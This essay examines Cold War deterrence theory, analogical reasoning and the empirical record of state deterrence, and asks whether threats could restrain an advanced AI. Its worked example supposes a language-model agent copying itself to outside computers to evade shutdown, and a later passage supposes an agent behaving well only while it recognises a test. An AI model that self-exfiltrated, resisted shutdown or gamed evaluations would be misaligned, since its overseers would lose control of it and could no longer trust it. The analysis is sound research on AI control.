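# Deterrence and other human strategic analogies as guides to reasoning about advanced AI

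## What deterrence is and what it needs in order to work

Deterrence means keeping someone from acting by making them expect that acting will leave them worse off. Parents try it on children, and courts try it on would-be thieves. Most of the theory comes from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union tried to deter each other with nuclear weapons. People who think about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often borrow this theory. They picture a powerful AI system as something like a rival state and ask whether the threats that restrain states could also restrain an AI. Whether the comparison works depends on what deterrence requires of the party being threatened.

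Much of the vocabulary comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle, 2020) traces the sustained modern study of the subject to his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Schelling was already developing the ideas in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he complained that deterrence had no scientific literature comparable to the one on smog or Asiatic flu.

### The basic terms

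Deterrence is a form of coercion. *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of Schelling's 1966 book, distinguishes coercion from brute force, which gets its result whatever the other side wants. Coercion works through the other side's choice, so it needs a party who has something to lose and who can avoid the loss by giving way. Schelling added that a threat of pure damage "will not work against an unmanned vehicle". Prison can serve as either brute force or coercion. A large number of prisoners indicates success if the aim is to keep criminals off the street, but a small number does if the aim is to frighten people out of crime.

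Coercion also includes compellence, a word Schelling coined in the chapter *The Art of Commitment* for using threats or force to make someone do something or stop what they have begun. It is usually harder than deterrence, because the threatener has to make the first move. A driver who parks across a road to deter others from coming through can then wait, but a driver who wants the parked car gone has to drive at it too fast to stop, so that only the other driver can prevent the crash. Compellence also needs a deadline, and it raises the question of how far the other side must go or how much it must do, which a demand to stay put does not. Giving way to compellence is conspicuous, whereas someone who was deterred can claim they never meant to act.

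Deterrence works either by punishment, which threatens a loss after the act, or by denial, which makes the act unlikely to succeed. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, gives economic sanctions against an aggressor as an example of punishment and arming the aggressor's intended victim as an example of denial. (MAIM stands for "mutual assured AI malfunction", a proposal for states to deter one another's AI projects.) Denial is close to plain obstruction, which is brute force in Schelling's sense. A locked door obstructs a burglar who didn't know it was locked. The lock deters a burglar only if he stays at home because he expects it to hold.

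A threat is credible to the extent that its target expects the threatener to carry it out. Punishment comes too late to prevent the act and usually harms the punisher too, so the target may reasonably suspect a bluff. Schelling kept the word "threat" for these cases, where the threatener would rather not follow through. He preferred "warning" for cases where the threatener would want to follow through anyway. For example, a homeowner who tells a trespasser she will call the police is giving a warning, while one who says she will shoot is making a threat. One way to make a threat credible is commitment, a step that binds an agent to act in a certain way later. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, so an enemy who knows this has to expect it to fight.

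Assurance is the threatened party's reason to expect that the threatener will spare it if it complies. In Schelling's example, "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it also implies "And if you stop I won't." Without that assurance, the person at gunpoint has no reason to stop.

Nuclear deterrence also requires a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) argued that owning the bomb was not enough, contrary to common belief, because a first strike could destroy even a force capable of devastating the enemy. A journalist had written that attacking would be folly even if the Russians had ten thousand missiles and America had ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, replied that even if the ten bombers were dispersed and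 heavily sheltered, the chance of any one of them surviving such an attack would be about one in a million.

When each side has a secure second strike, the situation is usually called mutual assured destruction, or MAD. *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a set of university teaching notes, dates MAD between the two superpowers from 1968. The word "mutual" can mislead, because the balance can be unstable even when each side is able to destroy the other. In Schelling's account, it is stable only when neither side's first strike can destroy the other's ability to strike back. He contrasted this with the revolver of the Old West, which let either of two men kill the other but did not ensure that both would die, and so rewarded whoever drew first.

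### A formula for when a threat works

A little arithmetic ties most of these terms together. Suppose an actor would gain B by acting. It expects to suffer a loss L with probability q if it acts, and with probability r even if it complies. Acting is then worth B − qL to it, and complying is worth −rL. The threat deters when complying is worth more, that is, when

B < (q − r)L

Suppose B = 10, L = 100 and q = 0.3. If the actor is sure that compliance will keep it safe, r is 0, the right-hand side is 30, and the threat deters. Now suppose the actor suspects that it will probably get hurt sooner or later whatever it does, so that r is 0.25. The right-hand side falls to 5, which is less than B, and the actor goes ahead. The threat is as credible as before, since q has not changed, but compliance now protects the actor much less. With these values of B, L and q, the threat fails once r reaches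 0.2.

Increasing the penalty is a poor remedy. At r = 0.25 the loss would have to exceed 200 before the threat worked again, and if r equals q, no penalty deters. Denial works better here. If new defences cut the act's chance of success to 40%, its expected gain falls from 10 to 4, and the expected loss of 5 that the threat still adds is enough to deter it.

The economics of law enforcement reached the same structure from a different starting point. *Law, public enforcement of*, a survey article by Polinsky and Shavell (2008), begins with the probability and size of sanctions and adds mistakes as an extension. In the standard theory, convicting an innocent person weakens deterrence in the same way as acquitting a guilty one (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012). This follows from the formula, in which adding 0.1 to r weakens deterrence exactly as much as subtracting 0.1 from q.

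The nuclear version is due to Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, also written at RAND. He imagined a Soviet planner choosing between waiting and striking. Striking brings the outcome "we struck first". Waiting brings peace, unless the Americans attack, in which case it brings "they struck first". There is therefore a critical risk, a probability of American attack above which striking looks better than waiting:

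critical risk = (value of peace − value of striking first) / (value of peace − value of being struck first)

If peace is worth 0, striking first −40 and being struck first −100, the critical risk is 0.4. A planner who thinks an American attack is as likely as not will therefore strike, even though striking is far worse for him than peace. The relevant probability is that of being attacked while waiting, which is the r of the simpler formula.

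Ellsberg applied the idea to unprotected American missiles in Europe. They would add little to retaliation, since a Soviet first strike could destroy most of them on the ground. But they would make an American first strike more damaging, which lowers the Soviet critical risk and gives Soviet planners more reason to expect such a strike. Weapons bought to deter an attack could therefore make one more likely. Pauly (2025) finds a wider pattern of this kind in *The Art of Coercion*, a study of attempts to stop countries acquiring nuclear weapons. Pauly calls it the assurance dilemma, in which steps that make a threat more believable tend to make the promise of restraint less believable.

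The formula is crude. It assumes that an actor weighs gains and losses in strict proportion to their probabilities, but a cautious actor might refuse a gamble with an expected gain, and a desperate one might take a gamble with an expected loss. It also assumes that the loss is the same size whether it falls on the guilty or the compliant. Schelling defended the assumption of rational calculation as a benchmark that makes theory possible, and left open how close real behaviour comes to it. He also noted many ways to depart from it, including muddled values, bad arithmetic, and messages that never arrive. It seems right to use the formula as a benchmark here too, because if a threat fails even on these generous assumptions, there is little reason to rely on it.

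### The six conditions

Each term in the inequality makes a demand on the world. Spelled out, the demands come to six.

1. **The other side decides as one actor.** The formula has one B, one L and one pair of expectations, all belonging to whoever makes the choice. Governments fit this only roughly. Schelling warned that changing the minds of individuals may not be enough to coerce a government, because the people who feel the threat may not be the people in charge. Hitler, he wrote, was uncoercible; some of his generals could be coerced, but their plot failed. Threats can still work on groups, then, but only if whoever fears the loss can control the act.

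2. **It would lose something it values.** If L is zero, so is everything on the right-hand side. The threatener also has to know what the other side treasures, which is easy to get wrong with an unfamiliar opponent. Schelling doubted that a French officer could work out by introspection what penalty would deter an Algerian insurgent.

3. **It learns of the threat and understands it.** Both q and r are expectations in the other side's head. A penalty that it has never heard of leaves them where they were, and so does a warning it cannot make sense of. Inability to hear can even be an advantage. The secret ballot protects voters from intimidation because they have no means of proving how they voted, so any punishment would bear no relation to what they actually did.

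4. **It expects the threat to be carried out.** This is credibility, the size of q, and q is usually a product of several doubts. An actor that sees a 60% chance of getting caught, and a 50% chance that whoever catches it will go through with the penalty, arrives at the 0.3 of the worked example. It can also look for ways round the threat. Schelling described intruders who start with something too small to provoke a response and then enlarge it by imperceptible degrees, so that the moment for punishment never quite arrives.

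5. **It expects to be spared if it complies.** This is assurance, and it keeps r low. A promise alone may not achieve it. According to *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, belief in such promises depends on the coercer's power and on its reputation for restraint, and a party dealing with a new kind of opponent may have no reputation to draw on.

6. **The threatener can punish now and will still be able to later.** Punishment follows the act, so what counts is the power that remains afterwards, as Wohlstetter insisted. Power can also drain away slowly. If the other side expects the threatener to be much weaker in five years, it can behave perfectly for five years and then act, and the threat will have bought a delay.

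Deterrence can fail even when all six conditions are met, because B may be too large. It can also fail if just one condition is lost, and strength in the others may not make up for it.

Other lists divide the conditions differently. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, draws on Schelling to list clear communication, knowledge of what the adversary values, credibility and reassurance, which match conditions 3, 2, 4 and 5. MIRI's seven-point checklist treats the forbidden line much more carefully, covering whether anyone can monitor it and whether the unwanted act is possible without crossing it. Those points bear on q and matter a good deal when the act is hard to see. The checklist has no entry for assurance or for condition 1. Omitting condition 1 is understandable in a discussion of governments, because treating a state as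 one person is so habitual that few writers defend it.

### Three claims about AI and deterrence

Discussions of AI and deterrence tend to run together three claims that need separate evidence.

One idea is that states can deter each other over AI, for instance by threatening to sabotage a rival's most dangerous projects. Here governments make and receive the threats, and the AI is property at risk, like a dam or a shipyard. Lonergan usefully distinguishes between AI as the thing states want to deter and AI as a tool for deterring, but both concern dealings among people and their organisations.

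Another claim, and the main subject here, is that people can deter an AI, so that a system inclined to do something harmful would hold back because it expected people to make it worse off if it did. The AI is the threatened party, so it has to satisfy conditions 1 to 5, and the people have to satisfy condition 6. The claim applies only to a system that would gain something by the act. If B is zero or less, there is nothing to deter, and building systems of that kind is a different project. The claim also does not cover switching a system off by surprise or locking it out of a network, which are brute force and do not need the system's cooperation.

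The remaining claim is that an AI can deter people by threatening something they care about. People can clearly fear a loss, so the open questions are whether the AI has the power to do harm and whether anyone would believe its promises of restraint.

Accepting or rejecting one of these claims doesn't settle the others. The United States and China might deter each other over AI even if threats had no effect on the AI systems themselves.

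Language-model agents are, for now, the closest thing to a threatened AI that researchers can study. A language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce plausible continuations, and usually trained further to follow instructions. It becomes an agent when other software lets it choose and take actions, such as running a command or sending an email, and returns each result so that it can choose the next action. Such an agent can read a threat in plain English and write a sensible reply. This ability goes some way towards meeting condition 3, but it is very weak evidence about condition 2, because a program can describe a loss fluently even if it has nothing to lose.

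## How to set out an analogy so that it can be tested

Treating an AI as a rival state is an argument by analogy. Such an argument starts from a fairly well-known case, the source, and draws a conclusion about a less familiar one, the target. Here the source is usually the Soviet Union, and the target is an AI system, perhaps one that nobody has built yet. Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) gives the basic form: the source resembles the target in some known ways and has a further feature, so the target has that feature too. Both good and bad arguments fit this form, and Bartha thinks nobody has come close to a general rule for telling them apart. But there are some good ways to find an argument's weak points.

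### Which resemblances count

Resemblances support an analogy's conclusion only if they are relevant to it, so counting them is not enough. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid observed that, like the Earth, other planets orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think that they had inhabitants too. His facts were right, but he didn't know what life depends on, so he couldn't tell whether any of these resemblances made inhabitants more likely.

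In 1921, the economist John Maynard Keynes called the features two cases are known to share the positive analogy, and their known differences the negative analogy. The neutral analogy covers features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target. The conclusion always concerns a neutral feature, because known similarities and differences don't need to be inferred.

In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out analogies in a table with one column for each of the two cases. The rows show resemblances between the cases, and the columns show causal links within each case. She required a causal link in the source between the shared features and the feature to be inferred. She also rejected an analogy if the target was known to lack something essential to the source. For example, physicists had developed the theory of heat conduction by comparing heat to a flowing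 fluid. On Hesse's view, that comparison became unacceptable once they discovered that heat, unlike the fluid, is not conserved.

In *Analogy*, the psychologist Gentner (2025) says that an analogy depends on whether the same relations hold in both cases, even if the things related look nothing alike. A locked door and a minefield look different, for example, but affect an intruder's plans in the same way. But people tend to think first of cases that look similar. In an experiment that Gentner describes, participants had to use an analogy to argue for a course of action in situations that matched the plots of popular films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% of participants used the film, compared with 30% when only the underlying structure matched.

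In ordinary life, assuming that things that look alike also work alike does limited harm, because they often do. But language models are trained to reproduce human text, so they would sound like people whether or not the processes producing that text resembled those in a person.

Matching relations can mislead too. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is frozen, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold hinders life, so the extra resemblance weakens the argument, and life was more likely on ancient Mars than it is on Mars today.

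Bartha's own theory sets two requirements for such cases. The first is to spell out how the shared features are connected to the outcome in the source. In mathematics the connection might be a proof, but in a forecast of behaviour it is normally a set of causes. The second is that nothing known about the target should rule out the same connection there. On this view, one missing cause can matter more than a dozen resemblances, and a difference that played no part in the outcome does not weaken the analogy. An AI's lack of a flag or territory, for example, matters only if flags or territory helped to make deterrence work.

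### How analogies have misled strategists

Leaders often cite history when they go to war. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) used interviews with senior officials and newly declassified documents to test whether historical analogies shaped the American decisions to intervene in Vietnam or only justified decisions already made. He argued that analogies do shape leaders' thinking. They help leaders define the situation, see what is at stake and identify a response, and then judge each option's chances of success, morality and dangers.

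The three most important analogies were Munich, where Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938; the Korean War; and Dien Bien Phu, the battle that France lost in Vietnam in 1954. Khong found that they could account for the choices officials made, including the details. Korea was a precedent for fighting, but also a reminder that China might join in, which helps explain why officials preferred gradual bombing to something heavier. This fit with the details is better evidence of the analogies' influence than speeches are, because a speechwriter can find a precedent for almost anything.

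The best-known remedy comes from *Thinking in Time* (1986), by the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May. One of their cases is President Truman's response to North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. Truman believed that communism was behaving as Hitler, Mussolini and the Japanese had in the 1930s. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Neustadt and May thought that Truman drew the wrong conclusion even if the parallel was sound. The lesson of the 1930s was to stop an invasion and restore the border. Truman went on to invade North Korea, which the analogy did not support, and China entered the war.

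Neustadt and May advised decision-makers to separate what they know from what is unclear and what they presume, and then to list similarities and differences. The Belfer Center's *Applied History Manifesto* describes May's version, in which the two lists go on either side of a line down a sheet of paper, and anyone who cannot find three similarities and three differences should consult a historian. One of the manifesto's writers used the method to compare American and Chinese leaders with Europe's leaders in 1914, and found seven of each. He concluded that war was more likely than he had thought, but still unlikely. He could not have reached that conclusion from equal counts alone, so he must also have weighed the items.

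A list of differences can also mislead while being largely accurate. In a 1965 memo, reproduced by Digital History as *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965*, President Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, argued that America's position was not fundamentally like that of France before its defeat. France had been a colonial power, divided at home and worn down by seven years of war. France and its local allies had fielded 470,000 men, whereas the United States had fewer than 70,000 in Vietnam, and 62% of Americans approved of Johnson's handling of the crisis.

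Neustadt and May objected that Bundy had compared France at the end of its war with America near the start of its own. France in 1950 or 1951 would have been a fairer match, and the useful question was whether America in 1968 might come to resemble France in 1954. Troop numbers and public support were the sort of thing a long war would change. Bundy came close to seeing this when he wrote that neither side's power had been fully engaged "as yet". Comparisons with AI carry the same risk, because a difference that holds for this year's systems may disappear in next year's.

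It is less clear how much the lists help. The book's main success story is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which President Kennedy's advisers examined their analogies unusually carefully. But Donato (2024), in *A Framework for Foresight*, credits the comparison with Pearl Harbor with turning Kennedy against a sudden air strike, while Garzon (2023), in *Book Review of Thinking Time*, puts Pearl Harbor among the analogies that the advisers promptly dismissed. Both admire the book, but they disagree about which analogy influenced the decision, so the crisis is weak evidence for the method. The better argument for making lists is that they take little effort and give critics something specific to criticize.

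### The procedure, with an example

These lessons suggest seven steps. The example is the claim that an AI will be deterred as the Soviet Union was.

**1. The claim.** Truman's mistake shows why the claim should be narrow. "An AI will be deterred" doesn't specify which AI, from doing what, or by what threat. A testable version is that a language-model agent running inside the company that built it will not try to copy itself to outside computers, even though it would gain something by doing so, because it expects the company to shut it down for good if it tries.

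**2. Naming what produced the outcome in the human case.** The outcome is that Soviet leaders never launched a nuclear attack on the United States. Whether American threats were the reason is open to dispute, but if they were, the causes are the six conditions for deterrence, as they held in Moscow and Washington. Other facts about the Cold War, such as the rivalry between communism and capitalism, count as causes only if someone can explain how they made the threats work.

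**3. Mark each cause present, absent or unknown in the AI.** "Unknown" is a perfectly good answer, and with AI it will often be the right one. A first attempt might look like this:

| Cause | Soviet leaders | The agent | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| One actor decides | A small group controlled the weapons | Many copies may run at once, and it is unclear whether they would act together | Unknown |
| It has something to lose | Their lives, their rule and their cities | It can describe shutdown as a loss, which does not show that it minds | Unknown |
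| It understands the threat | They heard it often and in public | It can read the threat if someone puts it in front of it | Present |
| It expects punishment | They could see large American forces | It may think that nobody would notice | Unknown |
| It expects to be spared if it complies | They had some reason to think that restraint would keep the peace | The company will retire it eventually anyway, and a delay may or may not matter to it | Unknown |
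| The punisher keeps its power | Enough American weapons could survive a first strike | The company may be unable to reach a copy on outside computers | Absent |

The last row weakens the analogy most. If the agent succeeded, the act itself would put the copy out of reach, and shutting down the original might make little difference. The threat could still work against an agent that expected to be caught before it finished.

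**4. List features of the AI that have no human counterpart.** A comparison that starts from the human case will miss these. A company can restore an earlier version of its agent or put the agent through the same situation a thousand times. It can also retrain the agent to change what it wants, which the United States could not do with Soviet leaders. Retraining offers an alternative to deterrence, but it also complicates any deterrent threat, because an agent that cares about its present goals might count retraining as a loss.

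**5. Look for evidence from real systems.** In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory. He knew that metal points attracted the electricity and wondered whether they would also attract lightning. He had no causal account linking the twelve shared properties to this one, and he ended with "Let the experiment be made." A similar experiment for deterrence would give AI agents tasks in which breaking a rule gives them an advantage, and vary the penalty they are told about. If deterrence is at work, they should break the rule less often as punishment becomes more likely. They should go back to breaking it when they learn that they will suffer the same loss even if they comply.

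**6. A rival analogy.** A rival analogy is useful if it predicts something different. A corporation is one possible rival to the Soviet planner, but a trained dog gives a sharper contrast. The dog stays off the sofa because it was scolded in the past, and it could not understand a notice announcing a new penalty. If the agent is like the dog, it will read the notice and keep behaving as it was trained to, whereas if it is like the planner, it will adjust as soon as it has read the notice. The agent could also be a mixture, responding to some new threats because its training contained many stories about threats.

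**7. Say what would change the verdict.** By Donato's account, Neustadt and May asked what new evidence might change a current presumption. That question is best answered before the results come in, since almost any result can seem to fit afterwards. On the marks above, the Soviet case gives little reason to expect this threat to stop this agent. That would change if experiments showed several different agents responding to unfamiliar penalties in the way step 5 describes, and if there were also a reliable way to reach an escaped copy. The experimental result alone would still support deterring the agent from acts that leave it within the company's reach, such as cheating on an assigned task.

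### The dispute over comparing AI with human cases

People who defend analogies with AI often rely on the number and variety of precedents. To support the worry that a more capable system could take power from people, they can cite Cortés in Mexico, Pizarro in Peru, the East India Company in India, the Bolsheviks in Petrograd and, outside human history, rabbits in Australia. These cases differ so much that the pattern seems unlikely to depend on the peculiarities of any one of them. This argument is reasonable, and it is consistent with the textbook advice on analogy that several cases supporting the same conclusion are better than one.

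However, a list of takeovers leaves out the cases where no takeover happened. May compared Britain's responses to two rising powers around 1900. Britain became Germany's enemy, but it gave way to the United States in repeated disputes and stayed at peace. A list of conquests would leave out Britain's choice and the reasons for it. The conquests also had causes that an AI might lack. Pizarro, for example, arrived during a civil war, among people already weakened by disease. The precedents are good evidence that a small force can sometimes overcome a much larger society. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens, and no evidence of whether a threat would have stopped it.

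The warnings against nuclear analogies are qualified. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, finds partial value in the comparison and recommends Cold War deterrence theory to anyone who reads it with discernment. Its most concrete reservation is that the first AI to surpass people in every field would probably not produce the kind of evidence that a nuclear test does. British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters after the first Soviet test, and even then some senior officials in Washington doubted the news. The difficulty of detection matters a good deal to states that want to deter each other's AI projects, but less to a company dealing with its own system.

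A deeper reservation in the essay is that the doomsday device people feared in the Cold War was an object, whereas an AI might have a will of its own. So there are two nuclear analogies, one in which the AI is the bomb and one in which it is the Soviet Union. Lessons about guarding warheads or limiting their spread belong to the first analogy, and lessons about threats belong to the second, because nobody can deter a bomb. An argument that switches between the two fails Gentner's test of consistency, which requires each thing in the source to match only one thing in the target.

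*Today's AI Threat*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, proposes replacing nuclear war with nuclear winter as the model for the threat from AI. It warns that comparing AI with a sudden nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. It expects AI to disrupt global systems through uncertain, complex chains of effects, with disinformation and polarisation as early examples. The choice of analogy greatly affects the remedy. Nuclear winter is a side effect with no mind, so there is nobody to threaten except the people who might cause it. The analogy may suit disinformation well, but it leaves out the possibility of an AI that plans.

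Matthijs Maas reviews the metaphors people use for AI, and their influence on policy, in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*. He sorts 55 analogies into five categories, according to Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025). The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* reports his view that terms such as "our creation" and "agent" are not strictly right or wrong, but that policymakers should choose them carefully because they can shape the rules that follow. That seems correct for labels but is too lenient for forecasts. A forecast such as "this AI will hold back when threatened, as a rival state did" can turn out to be wrong, even if the label it rests on, "an AI is like a rival state", may be neither true nor false.

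### If there is no precedent, is analogy all there is?

A defender of analogy might accept all of this and reply that we have no alternative to it. Nobody has yet dealt with an AI that surpasses people in every field, so any forecast about one has to start from something else. The historian Robert Crowcroft, whom Donato quotes, calls the past "our sole repository for information about what works and what does not". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes archaeologists in the same predicament, who found odd marks on the necks of ancient Moche pots in Peru. Potters there today use similar marks to show which pots are theirs when they share a kiln, and that comparison may be the only way to learn what the ancient marks meant.

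An analogy isn't strong just because it is the only evidence available. If the best analogy is weak, it makes sense to treat its conclusion as tentative and prefer plans that don't depend on it. For example, a company that is unsure whether threats affect its AI agent can still block the agent's access to other networks.

The predicament is also less complete for AI than for the pots, because researchers can run experiments on language-model agents today, while the Moche potters are dead. Researchers also know a fair amount about how developers train these systems, which bears directly on what goals the systems might have. Some conclusions can also rest on theory rather than resemblance. The deterrence formula, for example, holds for any person or program that chooses by weighing expected gains and losses. Experiments can address whether a given AI chooses in that way.

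The objection still has some force for future systems. A result about today's agents is direct evidence about them, but applying it to a much more capable successor is another analogy, with the current model as the source, so the same seven steps apply. The current model will often be a better source than the Soviet Union, because developers may build its successor in much the same way, and more of the causes behind the result would then still be present. The main difference is capability, which could matter a great deal because a more capable agent might recognise the experiment as a test and behave well only until it was over.

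## What the record of deterrence between states shows

An analogy between AI and rival states is only as good as the evidence that threats restrained those states. Political scientists have tried to measure how often threats work by counting historical cases, but the best-known counts of the same cases differ greatly.

Nearly all of this counting concerns immediate deterrence, in which a defender tries to stop a rival that has already made threats or moved troops from going further. General deterrence keeps a rival from mounting a challenge in the first place, so it has failed once a crisis breaks out, as Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2025) observe. Researchers mostly study immediate deterrence because crises leave records, while invasions that a government never considered leave none.

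### One set of cases, two counts

Huth and Russett, in *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (1984), tested deterrence theory on 54 cases between 1900 and 1980 in which one state threatened another and a third tried to protect the threatened state. Protectors did better when they had close economic and political ties to the threatened state, and when the local military balance favoured them. Alliances and nuclear weapons made no systematic difference. In a later list of 58 cases, Huth and Russett counted 34 (59%) as successes.

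Lebow and Stein (1990), in *Deterrence*, reviewed most of the same cases and accepted only ten as deterrence encounters, with at most two successes. Both of these were unusual. In 1964 the United States warned Turkey not to invade Cyprus, putting Turkey's economic aid at risk but not threatening war. In 1967 Egypt deterred Israel from attacking Syria, but only for about a week.

The two teams agreed on what deterrence was but disagreed about how to recognise it, starting with how to tell whether the challenger had meant to attack. Huth and Russett judged intentions from what governments said and where they sent their troops, while Lebow and Stein also wanted documents and historical context. For the 1946 crisis over Turkey, Huth and Russett (1990), in *Testing Deterrence Theory*, cited British intelligence reports of Soviet military movements, while Lebow and Stein found no evidence that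 Moscow was planning an attack. The first method can mislead because governments sometimes move troops for show, and the documents needed for the second are unavailable for many crises. Huth and Russett also complained that Lebow and Stein had no fixed rules for judging intent, which made it hard to stop knowledge of how a crisis ended from influencing the judgement.

Scholars also disagreed about which act the defender was trying to prevent. In 1970 Syria sent forces into Jordan and then pulled back under Israeli and American pressure. Huth and Russett counted this as successful deterrence, because the deaths stayed below their cut-off of 200 to 250. Lebow and Stein called it compellence, because Syria had already attacked. In the Berlin blockade of 1948, deterrence failed if the aim was to prevent any challenge to West Berlin, but succeeded if the aim was to prevent war.

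Many crises also end in a bargain. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, asks how to classify a case where the defender threatens war but also makes its small ally give up some territory. The theory offers no way to classify it, because its only categories are attacking and not attacking. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence*, which introduced a newer dataset covering 1895 to 1985, added compromise as a middle outcome.

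Lebow and others had used case studies to argue that leaders do not behave as deterrence theory predicts. Achen and Snidal (1989) defended the theory in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*. They thought case studies were excellent for generating ideas but hopelessly biased as tests, and they criticised how scholars chose their cases. For example, one study had treated the 1958 crisis over Quemoy, an island held by Taiwan, as a success for deterrence, another had treated it as a failure, and a third had not counted it as a case at all. They also argued that the theory does not require leaders to calculate consciously, only to act as if they did. This defence is convincing, but flaws in the tests of a theory are not evidence that it is true, and Achen and Snidal were careful to say that "unrebutted" does not mean "supported".

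### Why crises give a distorted picture

Fearon thought that both teams had missed a more basic problem, a selection effect, in which whatever decides which cases researchers see also influences how those cases turn out. When a threat works well enough, no crisis occurs for researchers to count, so the crises that do occur involve an unusual number of determined challengers.

An invented example of 200 disputes shows how much this can matter. The defender's commitment looks firm beforehand in half of them and doubtful in the other half. In each half, 80 of the potential challengers are opportunists, who want an easy gain and will back down if the defender resists. The other 20 are determined and will fight if they start a challenge.

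| | Commitment looks firm | Commitment looks doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Never challenge | 85 | 20 |
| Challenge, then back down | 5 | 60 |
| Challenge, then attack | 10 | 20 |
| Success rate in crises | 5 of 15 (33%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |

The firm commitment halves the number of attacks, but a researcher who saw only the crises would find that threats failed more than twice as often when the commitment was firm. Lebow and Stein had kept only the cases in which both sides were clearly serious, so Fearon was not surprised that they found almost only failures. A more credible threat should still work better within a single crisis, and Fearon was not claiming that credibility does harm.

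Fearon illustrates this with two German decisions. In 1903 Germany was using warships to collect debts from Venezuela and did not expect the United States to object. When President Theodore Roosevelt massed a fleet in the Caribbean, Germany accepted arbitration, although it was far from clear that he would have fought. In July 1914 the German chancellor thought there was about an even chance that Russia would fight for Serbia, but he backed Austria's ultimatum anyway. Russia's mobilisation was a much more believable threat than Roosevelt's, but it failed because Germany had already accepted the risk of Russia fighting.

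Fearon chose these cases to fit the argument, so they prove little by themselves. Better support comes from Fearon's *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, which reanalysed Huth and Russett's data and found patterns consistent with selection. But a low success rate also fits Lebow and Stein's rival explanation, that leaders under strong pressure to act ignore warnings or react violently to them. The results also depend on the statistical model. When Signorino and Tarar (2006) modelled both sides' strategic choices, they found that nuclear weapons and alliances mattered, contrary to Huth and Russett's original result.

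Studies that look beyond crises have the opposite problem, because they can include countries that had no reason to fight. Achen and Snidal imagine a study of pairs of countries in which sharing a superpower ally seems to cut the risk of war by 10%. If half of the pairs never had any quarrel, the real effect on the other half is 20%. It is also hard to tell which peaceful pairs were deterred and which had no wish to fight. The invented table can separate them because it specifies what everyone wanted, but historians looking at a peaceful border don't have that information.

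### Nuclear threats that demand a concession

Compellent threats are easier to count than deterrent ones, because somebody usually has to state the demand. A deterrent threat can work without anyone voicing it, as Sechser points out in *Militarized Compellent Threats*. Sechser collected 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001, and the targets complied fully in 87 of them, or 41%. Deterrence may well be easier than compellence, but comparing this figure with Huth and Russett's 59% is poor evidence for that, because the two lists define success differently and their cases arose through different kinds of selection.

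In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) used the data to test whether nuclear weapons make a challenger's threats more likely to succeed. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger used no force. By this stricter measure, challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 20% of the time and those without succeeded 32% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant after they controlled for the stakes, conventional military strength and other factors.

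They argue that nuclear threats rarely force concessions because nuclear weapons can destroy a city but cannot capture one intact, using them would bring a huge international backlash, and a state making demands is rarely fighting for its survival. American threats failed to recover the spy ship USS *Pueblo* from North Korea in 1968 or the embassy hostages from Iran in 1979, although neither country had much to lose by releasing them. The poor record of nuclear compellence doesn't show that nuclear deterrence fails too, because a state defending its own existence has a much stronger reason to carry out a nuclear threat.

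If nuclear states made more difficult demands, this selection effect could hide an advantage from their weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that 51% of demands by nuclear challengers concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72% of demands by nonnuclear challengers. This comparison is reassuring but crude, because some territorial disputes matter much more than others. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of reviews of their book, raises the further concern that ambitious or threatened states are more likely to build nuclear weapons.

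A more basic objection is that most of these threats came from nuclear-armed states but did not invoke nuclear weapons. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, found only ten threats since 1945 that demanded a concession and invoked nuclear use. They judged three plausibly successful: those against Japan in 1945, in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and against China in 1969. With so few cases, reclassifying one or two would change the success rate a lot. Their distinction between expected and surprising threats is more useful. A government that knows about its rival's weapons takes them into account before it enters a crisis, so mentioning them later adds little. The 1945 threat was surprising because Japan had not known that the atomic bomb existed.

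### Two near misses

Counting threats leaves out accidents, including some alarming ones during the Cold War. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the missile crisis, American ships near Cuba dropped signalling charges to make Soviet submarines surface. The submarines' crews were suffering from extreme heat and failing equipment, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research library that publishes declassified documents. Burr and Blanton (2002) report in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the US Navy did not know the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes.

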